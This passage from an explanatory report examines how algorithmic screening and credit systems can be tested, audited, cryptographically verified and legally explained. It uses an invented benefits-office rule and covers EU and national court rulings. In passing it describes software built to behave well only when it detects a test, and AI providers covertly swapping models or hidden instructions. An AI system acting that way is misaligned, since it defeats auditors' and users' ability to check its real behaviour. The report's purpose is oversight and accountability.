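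The office might reply that a flag is equally reliable for both groups. That would be true if 120 of the 300 correct flags were in large households, because a third of the flags in each group would then be correct (120 of 360 in large households and 180 of 540 in the others). Both descriptions would be accurate. Loi and colleagues note that a system often cannot satisfy every definition of fairness at once, so they want its designers to declare which definition they chose and, if possible, why.

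### Whether a good system justifies its mistakes

Loi and colleagues argue that the office may have treated even the 600 wrongly flagged claimants justly. No system can avoid mistakes, because some of the information it would need does not exist, costs too much to collect or ought to stay private. They borrow an idea from Rawls, who held that if economic institutions are just and officials run them impartially, the shares people end up with are just too. They suggest that an algorithm is like an institution, so all its decisions, including the mistaken ones, are just if its goals are good, it meets them well enough and the office applies it consistently.

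They expect some people to accept the system in general but ask for an exception. In their example, a hospital allocates a scarce treatment by lottery until the head physician's son needs it, and the person in charge gives it to him directly. This is unfair to the other patients, and if everyone who asked got an exception, there would be no lottery.

The argument works best for the flag, since an office that cannot investigate every claim has to choose somehow. It works less well for any demand for repayment that follows. Rawls himself distinguished procedures that settle what the right result is, such as a fair bet, from procedures that only aim at a right result, such as a criminal trial. When a properly run trial convicts an innocent person, the result is still unjust. Whether a claimant was overpaid is also a fact that the office can get wrong, and a claimant who wasn't owes nothing,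 however good the system is. The argument suits parole better, because nobody can know in advance what a prisoner will choose to do.

Consistency can also make mistakes harder to bear, because a fixed rule gives the same answer whenever the inputs are the same. Rule B, which multiplies the number of late forms by household size, would flag a family of five every year if they always returned two forms late, no matter how often investigators found nothing wrong. A new lottery each year would spread the burden of investigation among households.

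The hospital example leaves room for exceptions based on evidence. If the office ignored late forms from anyone who could show she had been in hospital, it would still treat like cases alike and would probably catch almost as many overpayments. It would have to write the exception down and offer it to everyone.

Retraining a model raises a similar problem, because two people with identical facts may get different results if the office updates the model between their claims. Loi and colleagues would require the office to announce the update and justify it by a considerable improvement in performance.

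### Published rules for language models

Some AI companies publish the rules they want their language models to follow, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. The companies revise these documents, so anyone relying on one needs to know which version applied to the model in question.

In the terms of design publicity, these documents disclose goals but not workings. Abiri describes an early version of Anthropic's method, in which training rewarded the model for answers that fitted the written principles and penalised it for others. One principle concerned answers "inappropriate for young children". Parents can read that principle and argue about it, but they cannot learn from it how the model will distinguish a frank answer about puberty from an unsuitable one. The model learns that distinction in training, and nobody can read it in the model's weights.

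Abiri objects that Anthropic, a private company, wrote its constitution without any mechanism for democratic input. He proposes a public version, for which he suggests public hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations.

To meet the other demands of design publicity, a company would have to publish how often its model breaks each rule and show that the model the public uses is the one it tested. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without customers noticing, such as sending some requests to a smaller model at busy times, cutting reasoning time or changing the hidden instructions.

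If a benefits office used a language model to screen claims, the AI company's general rules would probably not cover how much weight to give late forms. The office's own instructions to the model would be closer to a screening rule, and the office itself would have to answer for them.

### Testing from outside

Outsiders can check some of an office's claims by submitting pairs of cases that differ in only one respect. Researchers have long done this without computers. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) cites a study in which car dealers offered women and members of minorities worse prices than white men who bargained in the same way.

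Suppose a tester wants to know whether the benefits office's system uses household size. She submits a claim with two late forms, 12 months at the address and a household of two, then changes only the household size.

| People in household | Rule A (flags at 70) | Rule B (flags at 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54, passes | 4, passes |
| 5 | 66, passes | 10, flagged |
| 6 | 70, flagged | 12, flagged |

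If the office uses Rule B, changing the household from two people to five gets the claim flagged, and the tester learns that household size alone can decide a case. If it uses Rule A, both claims pass, and she might wrongly conclude that household size makes no difference. The three extra people have added 12 points, and a sixth would bring the claim up to the cut-off. If the office showed her the scores, she would notice the effect of household size from the first two claims.

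A tester could try most of the realistic combinations of three inputs, but Rotterdam's model had 315. Even if each input could take only two values, there would be more than 10⁹⁴ combinations, so testers could try only a tiny fraction and not be certain about the rest. In a blog post about their proposal, *accountable algorithms* (2016), Kroll and his co-authors accept that testing with a broad set of inputs can help reveal some kinds of discrimination.

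Testing may also reveal a difference without explaining it. Kroll and colleagues mention a study in which researchers found that changing attributes such as gender affected the advertisements people saw, including those for high-paying jobs, but could not identify how this happened.

It can also be hard to know whether the tester has the real system. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, and a supplier could similarly write screening software that behaved well only when it detected a test. A tester who sent invented claims to a real benefits office might be charged with fraud, so the office would probably have to give her a copy of the system to test. She would then have to trust that the copy matched the system the office used on claimants.

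An overseer with deeper access can answer more questions. If she can read Rule B, she sees at once that it ignores the address. In a longer program, she can find where it starts to treat claims differently, sort claims into groups that it treats alike, and test one from each group. If she also has data about real claimants, she can check whether an input works as a proxy for nationality. Records of past decisions would show her how often staff overruled the system.

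Even full access to the code has limits. Kroll and colleagues give the example of Heartbleed, a serious security flaw that went unnoticed for two years in code that anyone could read. With a learned model, the source code may show only how the model learned, so a tester also needs the model itself. The tester must also know the conditions in which the system runs, since some programs give different results depending on the time of day or on other software.

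### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

A claimant who reads that the office has a screening rule may still wonder whether the rule selected her or an official singled her out on a whim. Kroll and colleagues want offices to be able to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they made their decisions under an announced set of rules and applied those rules consistently. They show how an office could prove this while keeping the rule itself secret.

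The proof relies on two tools from cryptography. One is a commitment, a short string of characters that a computer produces by combining a file with a random key. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the office cannot later produce a different file that fits it. The random key is essential for a rule as simple as Rule A, because without it an outsider could try millions of formulas until one gave the same string.

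The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces people that a statement about the sealed contents is true without revealing anything else about them. For example, a trader could prove that she had paid enough tax on her sales without disclosing her prices. The benefits office could use the two tools together as follows:

1. Before the year's claims arrive, the office seals its rule and publishes the resulting string in a dated public record, such as an official gazette.
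2. When it screens a claim, it seals the claimant's inputs and the result.
3. It produces a proof that the sealed rule, applied to the sealed inputs, gives the sealed result.
4. It sends the claimant the keys to her own inputs and result. She confirms that they say five late forms, 12 months, two people and "flagged", and uses independent software to check the proof against the string in the gazette.
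5. Journalists or campaigners check the proofs for all 10,000 claims, without learning anything about the claimants. Every proof refers to the same string, so the office must have used the same rule each time.
6. If a dispute reaches court, the judge can order the office to reveal the rule and can check that it fits the string.

It is possible to check a calculation without seeing it. Roughly speaking, the office's computer breaks the calculation into small steps, seals the intermediate values, and only then receives random questions about whether the steps fit together. The mathematics makes even one false step very likely to produce a wrong answer, and random numbers mixed into the answers hide the real values. In practice, software can derive the questions from the sealed values, so nobody has to be present to ask them.

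The office seals its rule before it sees the claims, so it cannot write a rule afterwards to catch a particular person. If it selects some claims at random, it must also be prevented from repeating the draw until it likes the result. Kroll and colleagues suggest generating all the random choices from one starting number, which could come from a public procedure such as rolling dice.

The rule may not stay completely secret, however. Although the proofs reveal nothing about it, claimants could work out much of the formula if enough of them compared their inputs and results.

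### What a proof leaves out

Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity does not guarantee good policy. An office that investigated one district more often because of how its residents voted could seal that rule and prove that it had followed the rule. Under Robodebt, such proofs would have confirmed that the government calculated debts with the same averaging formula, but not that the formula was lawful.

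A proof also does not show that the inputs were correct. If a clerk recorded a form as late when it arrived on time, the office could still produce a valid proof of the wrong result. The proof does not cover what investigators do after the system flags someone, either. An official could open an investigation without using the software, but the claimant's lack of a proof would be good evidence that something was wrong.

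An office can also prove some facts about its rule, for instance that changing a person's gender would not have changed her score. Such a proof rules out the most direct kind of discrimination but not discrimination through proxies. Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replies to Kroll and colleagues that bias often comes from wider social processes rather than the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. Amsterdam's training labels, which left room for caseworkers' prejudice, are an example.

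Newer methods can prove facts about how a model treats different groups. *FairZK* (2025) presents a system that lets the owner of a secret model prove that the model meets a mathematical measure of fairness, using its parameters and summary information about the inputs. The system generated a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. The public would still have to decide whether the measure was the right one. In the invented office, a proof that flags were equally reliable for both groups would be correct but would not reveal the 12.5 per cent figure.

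### Proofs for large models

An office should be able to produce these proofs with little computation for a rule like Rule A, which involves only a few sums. Proofs for large language models are much harder to produce, because these models perform billions of calculations for each token (a word or part of a word).

According to *DiFR* (2025), one system needed 803 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, and the paper calls current methods impractical for commercial services. The estimate may be too high, since a prover can wait until the answer is complete and process all the tokens in one run.

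More recent results are faster, but the times are not directly comparable because researchers use different computers and prove different things. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports 131 seconds to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, and less than half a second to check it. At that rate, the office could produce proofs for 10,000 claims in about 15 days on one such machine. But the 131-second figure comes from measuring the model's main operations separately, so a complete proof would probably take longer.

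Even GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards, can be slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports about 104 seconds for 16 tokens. The framework in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) is meant to support the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, with proofs that stay the same size however large the model is. This makes the proofs quick to check, but producing them may still take a long time.

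Some methods gain speed by giving up some secrecy. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) compares a new method with an older one that took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. The new method prepares its commitment in milliseconds and checks a proof in about 12 milliseconds. However, each proof reveals some of the model's weights and internal values, which a supplier with trade secrets might refuse to allow.

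Song, an independent researcher, points out that most full proofs cover a copy of the model that calculates in whole numbers, whereas the model in service works with rounded fractions. When two possible answers are nearly tied, the copy may produce a different one from the model in service, and an honest provider then cannot prove the answer it gave. Full proofs are also slow. The most efficient system Song knows of takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as a commercial service takes to process the text.

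Song instead proposes spot checks on the model in service. The provider seals a record of the whole calculation, and the proof covers only a random selection of its pieces. If half the pieces were wrong, 105 random checks would have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁵ chance of missing them all, so the provider's chance of escaping detection would be negligible even over 2⁶⁴ attempts. If only a tenth were wrong, the same certainty would take 691 checks.

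At Song's default setting, a provider could get just under half the work wrong every time and still pass. This may be good enough for a customer who suspects that the provider has switched to a cheaper model, because a switch would make nearly all the pieces of work wrong. It would not reassure a claimant, whose result could depend on one small change. Even with spot checks, a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took about 450 seconds. An office that wants to prove how it reached its decisions therefore has a good reason to choose a small model or a written rule.

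### A public decision and a human appeal

An office could publish good figures and flawless proofs for a system the public would never have agreed to. Some philosophers therefore hold that an office may use a learned model only if officials adopted it openly and for stated reasons, and people can appeal to a body that does not use such models.

In the invented case, a city council might vote on whether to accept 600 needless investigations to find 300 overpayments. It would also have to decide whether large households should bear 40 per cent of the needless investigations when they make up only 20 per cent of the claimants with no overpayment. The office can supply these figures, but the council has to judge whether they are acceptable. To do that, it would also need to know how much money the overpayments involve and how an investigation affects the people investigated.

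One vote would not be enough if the office later changed the model, because the new version might treat groups differently, as Amsterdam's adjusted Smart Check did.

The official who hears an appeal should start by asking whether the claimant was legally entitled to the money. She should look at the bank statements before she sees the system's score, if she needs to see it at all, because knowing that the system flagged the claimant could bias her judgement. If she used the same model to review the case, she would probably repeat any mistake it made.

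Much of the harm comes before there is a decision to appeal. A claimant whom investigators clear after a home visit has still been through the visit. The office therefore needs to accept complaints about its choice to investigate her, and whoever handles them needs access to the rule behind that choice.

Appeals also give a poor picture of the system. If one in ten of the wrongly flagged claimants complained, the appeal body would hear from 60 of the 600, perhaps mostly those with the time and confidence to write. It would hear from hardly any of the 100 people whose overpayments the system missed. It could correct individual cases but might never notice the difference between large households and others.

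Even when an appeal body notices a general problem, it may lack the power to fix it, as was true of the tribunal that repeatedly ruled against Robodebt's averaging. A stronger rule would require an office that loses several appeals on the same ground to review its system and reopen similar cases, including those nobody appealed.

### Seeing on the public's behalf

The public needs someone to confirm the office's figures and judge whether its reasons for secrecy are sound. Loi and Spielkamp argue that auditors can do this for the public, much as financial auditors examine company accounts that most people never see. Auditors need the right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers, and some authority must be able to punish an office that refuses or lies. In the public sector, both powers should come from laws made by citizens' representatives.

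An audit that an organisation arranges for itself may be much weaker. A company that hires its own auditor can limit the auditor's questions, and the main penalty for a bad result is damage to the company's reputation. Loi and Spielkamp think such an audit produces accountability only if the company's reputation depends on how well it controls its systems. They examined 16 sets of guidelines for AI in the public sector and found little awareness of the different rights that public disclosure and auditing depend on.

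Even an audit that improves the system has to answer to the public if people are to govern themselves. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a government that uses software from a company whose chief executive has wiser principles than the government does. People might be better off, but they would not be governing themselves. They keep some control if their legislature decides what auditors may demand and what happens to an office that fails an audit.

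An auditor can establish facts for the public but should not make all of the public's judgements. She can confirm that the office wrongly flagged 240 people in large households, and that the rule she examined matches the string in the gazette. Whether that burden is acceptable is a political question, and if her certificate said only "passed", the public could not see how she had answered it. Her report should state the questions she asked, the access she had, the standard she applied and the figures she found, leaving out only details that have to stay secret.

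The auditor may also fail to notice problems that claimants would see immediately. Someone who has never needed benefits might not think to test how the system treats women who moved to escape violent partners. Claimants' organisations should therefore be able to propose tests, even if only the auditor can run them.

Auditors can be careless or too close to the organisations they examine. Loi and Spielkamp remark that systems of financial oversight often fail, "sometimes spectacularly", and they want the law to set out auditors' responsibilities and liabilities. A second auditor appointed to check the first could have the same faults. It is probably more useful to reduce how much people have to take on an auditor's word.

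Commitments can help with this. If two auditors receive models that match the same published string, they know they have the same model and can repeat each other's tests. In a procedure by Liang and colleagues, the developer seals the model before the auditor chooses the test cases, so the developer cannot prepare the model for them. The developer then proves how the model performed, and the proof could include the gap between the model's errors for two groups. Other people can check the proof without seeing the model.

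The procedure still assumes that the auditor follows the rules and reports the outcome correctly. It also lets her choose the cases. If she left out large households, the proof would still be valid, but nobody would learn how often the system wrongly flagged them. An office that could choose and replace its own auditor might look for one who chose easy cases. A legislature could appoint her instead, and require her to publish the test cases afterwards so that others could see what she left out.

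## Legal rights to an explanation

An auditor can answer the public's questions about a system, but several laws also entitle individuals, such as the claimant the benefits office flagged, to answers about their own cases. Most of these laws entitle her to information about how the system produced its output, and a few require the office to explain what justifies its decision.

### The duty to state reasons

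Public bodies had to explain their decisions long before they used software. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires them to give reasons for administrative decisions. EU judges expect a statement clear enough for the person affected to learn why the institution acted and for a court to review the act. These rules bind EU bodies, so how far a national benefits office must explain its decisions to claimants depends largely on national law.

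Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 normally requires an authority to say which legal provisions it applied and which circumstances were decisive if its decision is likely to affect someone's situation more than slightly. The Act also allows automated decisions, and the same duty applies to them. An authority may leave out the reasons in some cases, such as when a decision is urgent or when secrecy is necessary to protect national security or someone's privacy. Even then, it should if possible give the reasons afterwards to a party who needs them to protect her interests.

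Suppose a Swedish office demands money back from the claimant. A letter saying that she scored 72 points would probably not be enough, because a score is neither a legal provision nor a circumstance of her life. If the letter instead said that she earned 9,000 kronor in March, did not report it and must repay part of her benefit under a named section of the law, she could deny the earnings or argue that the section does not apply to her. That letter would also link the law to the facts of her case, as Beckman and his co-authors think a legitimate decision must.

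The duty to give reasons applies to decisions, and an office will probably treat opening an investigation as only a step towards one. A claimant whom investigators visit and then clear may therefore never receive a statement of reasons. When an official does write a statement, she can give sound legal grounds for a repayment without explaining why she looked at that file rather than another. The duty also does not extend to private lenders.

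### What the GDPR offers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers companies as well as public bodies. Article 13 applies when an organisation collects data directly from a person, and Article 14 when it gets the data from somewhere else. Both require the organisation to tell her, without waiting for a request, if it makes certain kinds of automated decisions. Article 15 gives her the right to ask whether it does. Under all three, she is entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and to learn the significance and likely consequences of such decisions for her.

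These are the decisions described in Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. If a law authorises the automation, as it usually would for a benefits office, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards.

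For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation. It mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in recital 71, which is part of the preamble and does not create duties by itself. Sceptics argued that an organisation owed people only a general description of its system, which it could write before deciding anyone's case.

The word "solely" in Article 22 also excludes many systems. In Amsterdam, an employee checked each flagged application before anyone investigated it. If that employee really could overrule the software, the city could argue that no decision had rested solely on the software and that the article did not apply.

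### A score that somebody else uses

An organisation can also avoid Article 22 by having one body compute the score and another act on it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, relied on this division. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, an applicant who was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score asked the agency about the logic behind it. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It said that it only supplied a number and that its customers made the decisions.

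An administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing the score was itself an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU ruled that it can be, if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract with the person, according to the ruling as quoted by the law firm Michalsons.

The Court wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency would then owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no one invokes it. It left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception for credit scoring.

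The SCHUFA ruling should help people refused by a human official who barely looked beyond a score. It may also help the flagged claimant, since an investigator who nearly always follows the system draws strongly on it. But this second point is an inference. The case concerned two organisations and a refused loan, and the benefits office would argue that being investigated is much less serious than being refused.

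*How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the SCHUFA judgment did not settle how much an organisation has to reveal once Article 22 applies. The Court took up that question in an Austrian case about a cheap phone contract.

### Why a formula is not enough

A woman known in the court papers as CK wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The phone company turned her down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk. When she asked the agency how it had reached this result, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score, which showed that her credit was very good.

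The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain, and a federal court confirmed in October 2019 that it had broken the GDPR. The agency gave her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had already said enough. CK then went to Vienna's administrative court, which appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert listed:

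- the data about her that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value the agency had given her for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over a year, so that CK could check whether the agency's explanation was true. The Vienna court thought this important because any organisation could send a false explanation if nobody could check it, and there were clear signs that the one CK received was false.

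The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that Article 15 does give people a genuine right to an explanation. The judges compared translations of the GDPR, in which "meaningful" sometimes means useful or relevant, and "logic" becomes "procedure" in Czech and "principles" in Polish. They treated these meanings as complementary. They also reasoned that the information should help people contest automated decisions, which they cannot do effectively without understanding the reasons for them. A person affected by such a decision can therefore demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form.

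An organisation does not satisfy this duty by handing over a complex formula or a detailed account of every step, since most people could follow neither. It also can't use complexity as an excuse for saying less. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a counterfactual explanation of CK's result.

The benefits office could answer the claimant by sending her Rule A, which is short enough for many people to follow, although she might need help with it. It could instead tell her that it would have cleared her with four late forms, which is easy to understand but also true under Rule B. Or it could explain that it adds points for late forms and larger households, subtracts points for time at the same address, and would have cleared her with four late forms or after 17 months at her address. This last answer seems closest to what the CJEU meant by the procedure actually applied.

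The word "actually" also matters because some philosophers would accept an argument supplied by a second program, which the model may never have used. Such an argument would not satisfy Article 15, because the person affected has a right to know what really happened to her data.

The Court used "principles" to mean the way a system turns data into a result, rather than anything like Kant's maxims or Rawls's public reasons. It cited official guidelines that tell organisations to give people either the rationale behind a decision or the criteria used to reach it. A lender could therefore disclose that it gives younger applicants lower scores, without justifying the practice. To force the lender to justify it, CK would need another law, such as one against discrimination.

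### Weighing a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law supported the company, because it generally denied people access to their data when access would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a law, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of every conflict between access and secrecy in advance. The GDPR protects trade secrets, but companies cannot use that protection to refuse a person all information.

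The Court instead requires an organisation that considers some of the information secret to give that information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the interests on both sides and decides whether the person may see all of it or only part. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data, as the expert's list of scores might.

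The European procedure is considerably better than what happened in Wisconsin, where neither Loomis nor the judges who approved his sentence knew the weights behind his risk score. In Europe, someone independent sees the disputed material, and the company cannot end the dispute by calling it secret. A secret scoring rule would need a similar independent check to pass a general version of Kant's publicity test.

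The Court said little about how much weight each interest should have. In a case like CK's, a judge might tell her which data counted for or against her but withhold the exact numbers. That would probably let her spot a mistake in her file. But she would have to trust the judge's conclusion that the agency's account was true, and the judge might well need an expert's help to reach that conclusion.

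The procedure is also slow. In a dispute over €10 a month, more than five years passed between the federal court's ruling in CK's favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, which did not decide her case. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), explains that the national court must decide it, and that other national courts must follow the ruling if they face a similar issue. Few people would pursue a phone company for so long. Most will benefit because organisations write better letters when they know what a court could order.

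### Proposals to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. At present, companies can argue about whether automation is "necessary" for a contract when a person could have made the same decision. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* explains that under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even in that case. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

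The change mainly affects when organisations may automate decisions, not what they must explain. It could still affect people like CK, because a lender with more freedom to automate has less reason to keep staff who can answer questions.

It is uncertain whether the amendment will survive. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, that seemed to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. The talks then stalled, and the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that ambassadors had taken the text off their agenda. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

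Another part of the Council's position could affect people who ask for explanations. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports that it would make "unfounded or excessive" requests easier for organisations to deal with. An organisation that receives repeated questions about one score might be tempted to call them excessive.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

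The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation, set out in the European Commission's *Article 86*, which can apply even if the decision was not solely automated. A person can invoke it if an organisation based a decision about her on output from a high-risk AI system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

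The high-risk systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and public benefits. Article 86 excludes the Annex's critical infrastructure systems, such as those for electricity and road traffic. Other EU or national laws can make further exceptions. The right also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same one. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, concludes that Article 86 matters only when a person has no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

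If software alone refuses someone a loan, she would seek an explanation under the GDPR. If a loan officer refuses her after considering a score along with other evidence, she may need Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Article 86 fills the largest gap in the GDPR, since an organisation can't avoid the article merely by having a person sign the decision.

The flagged claimant might still have trouble using this right. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, or to grant, reduce or reclaim them. The office could say that its system only chooses whom to investigate. If it uses Rule A, it could add that the formula is not AI, since the Act's preamble excludes systems that simply carry out rules written entirely by people, a distinction the GDPR does not make.

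"The main elements of the decision" could mean the facts that counted most or the grounds that support the decision. BEUC, which represents consumer organisations across Europe, interprets the phrase broadly in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It argues that an explanation has to let people recognise a breach of their rights and complain about it, which could require an organisation to reveal that nobody effectively supervised the system or that its data were biased. BEUC wants official guidelines to say so. It also wants organisations to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and to give reasons promptly if they refuse one.

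BEUC's interpretation fits the purpose of the right, but BEUC reads a lot into a short phrase. Few organisations will volunteer that their data were biased, and many will not know.

### When Article 86 applies

Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. The Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* also treats the delay as limited to Chapter III.

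People have formally had the right to an explanation under Article 86 since August 2026, but it may be hard to use before December 2027, because the article that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III. An organisation could argue that no such system legally counts as high-risk yet. A person seeking an explanation could answer that Article 86 refers to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the list already exists. The text is unclear about which reading is correct.

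A transitional rule could delay the right much longer. If a high-risk system was already on the market or in service before the postponed duties begin, the Act applies to its operators under the amended Article 111 only when the design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the Omnibus's preamble, the exemption covers a type and model, so a new copy of an old system is exempt too. A bank that installed a scoring system in 2026 and never significantly changed its design could therefore argue, even in 2035, that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86.

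### Italian teachers and the rule behind the software

National judges have sometimes demanded more than the EU's rules do. In 2015 Italy hired a large number of teachers and used software to allocate them to posts. Some were placed in types of school where they had never worked, although posts that matched their preferences were available, and they could not find out why.

In April 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for the teachers in judgment 2270. It accepted the use of software for such tasks, which it thought could make administration faster and more impartial. But it treated the algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, subject to the ordinary principles of administrative law. The rule therefore had to be "knowable", meaning that people had to be able to learn who had designed the algorithm, how they had developed it, how it reached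 decisions, what priorities it used and which data it treated as relevant.

The Council of State also held that the authority must translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. Judges can then ask whether that rule is lawful and reasonable. The failure to explain how the software had allocated the posts was enough by itself to make the procedure unlawful.

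Like the judges in Luxembourg, the Italian court thought that people learn too little from a formula alone. But it went further towards publicity, because an authority has to defend a legal rule. If the benefits office had to state Rule A as a legal rule, it would write something like "larger households are more likely to face investigation", and a judge could ask what purpose this serves.

In December 2019, in judgment 8472 and two others, the Council of State added that an algorithm should not be the only basis for a decision and must not discriminate. It also rejected the suppliers' claim to confidentiality, reasoning that a company that supplies software for the exercise of public power accepts the transparency that comes with that power. Dun & Bradstreet's argument would have failed under this principle, though it was selling to a phone company rather than the state.

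A hand-written allocation rule is fairly easy to translate into legal language, but it is much less clear what an office could write about Rotterdam's model of 500 decision trees. If the office could not state a rule, the 2019 reasoning suggests that it should not use the model to decide cases.

### A French limit on systems that change themselves

France's Constitutional Council reached a similar conclusion more directly in June 2018, when it reviewed a law that let public authorities make decisions about individuals solely by algorithm (decision 2018-765 DC). It upheld the law because of the conditions the law set. The authority has to state that it used an algorithm and, if an affected person asks, explain the main features of how it works. The person can appeal, and the authority may not then rely on the algorithm alone. The authority also may not decide by algorithm alone when the decision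 uses sensitive data, such as data about health or religion.

If an authority cannot explain how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use that algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. The federal court in Houston took much the same approach to a supplier's secrets. This rule is simpler than weighing each secret separately, and it puts pressure on authorities to check a supplier's terms before they buy.

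The Constitutional Council also required the authority to keep control of the system as it changes, so that the authority can explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case. The Council concluded that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

The ruling does not ban machine learning. Many models stay fixed until staff replace them, and an authority could test and approve each version. But someone must also be able to explain the approved version in detail, so a complicated model might still not qualify. The ruling covers only decisions made by algorithm alone, so an authority may still use an opaque model to advise its staff.

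### The Dutch court and SyRI

SyRI, the system in the Dutch case, combined data from several government bodies to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. It produced a "risk report" on them for possible investigation, but did not decide anything itself. The law allowed it to use 17 broad categories of data, including work, debts, housing and education. The state refused to publish the risk model or its indicators because people might adapt their behaviour to them. The state also had no duty to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or issued a report on them.

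Civil society groups sued, and in February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system not transparent and verifiable enough to strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy. The state had not given even the court enough information to check its description of how SyRI worked. The judges also noted that the authorities had used SyRI only in "problem districts", which created a risk of bias against poorer people and migrants that outsiders could not assess.

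This case would help the hypothetical claimant most, because it concerned selection for investigation. The court held that a risk report has a significant effect on a person's private life even though it has no direct legal effect. It did not decide whether a report was an automated decision under Article 22, because the human rights convention was enough to settle the case.

The judgment removed the legal basis for the system, but it did not give any individual an explanation. A claimant who wants to know why an office flagged her last year would still have to use the GDPR. The case shows that a court can act on a lack of verifiable information without proof that a system is biased.

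### Refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the required score.

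The official commentary on Regulation B allows a lender to give reasons for refusing credit that contain little detail. The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying whether she had lived at her address for too short a time. It must name the factors that really led to the refusal, even if she can't see what they have to do with repaying a loan, as in the commentary's example of the age of her car.

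This gives people information quickly and without a lawsuit, and it can expose a factual mistake or a suspicious factor. It does not require the lender to show that it makes sense to consider the age of a car. As in Luxembourg, complexity is not an excuse, because a lender with a complicated model must still identify the factors.

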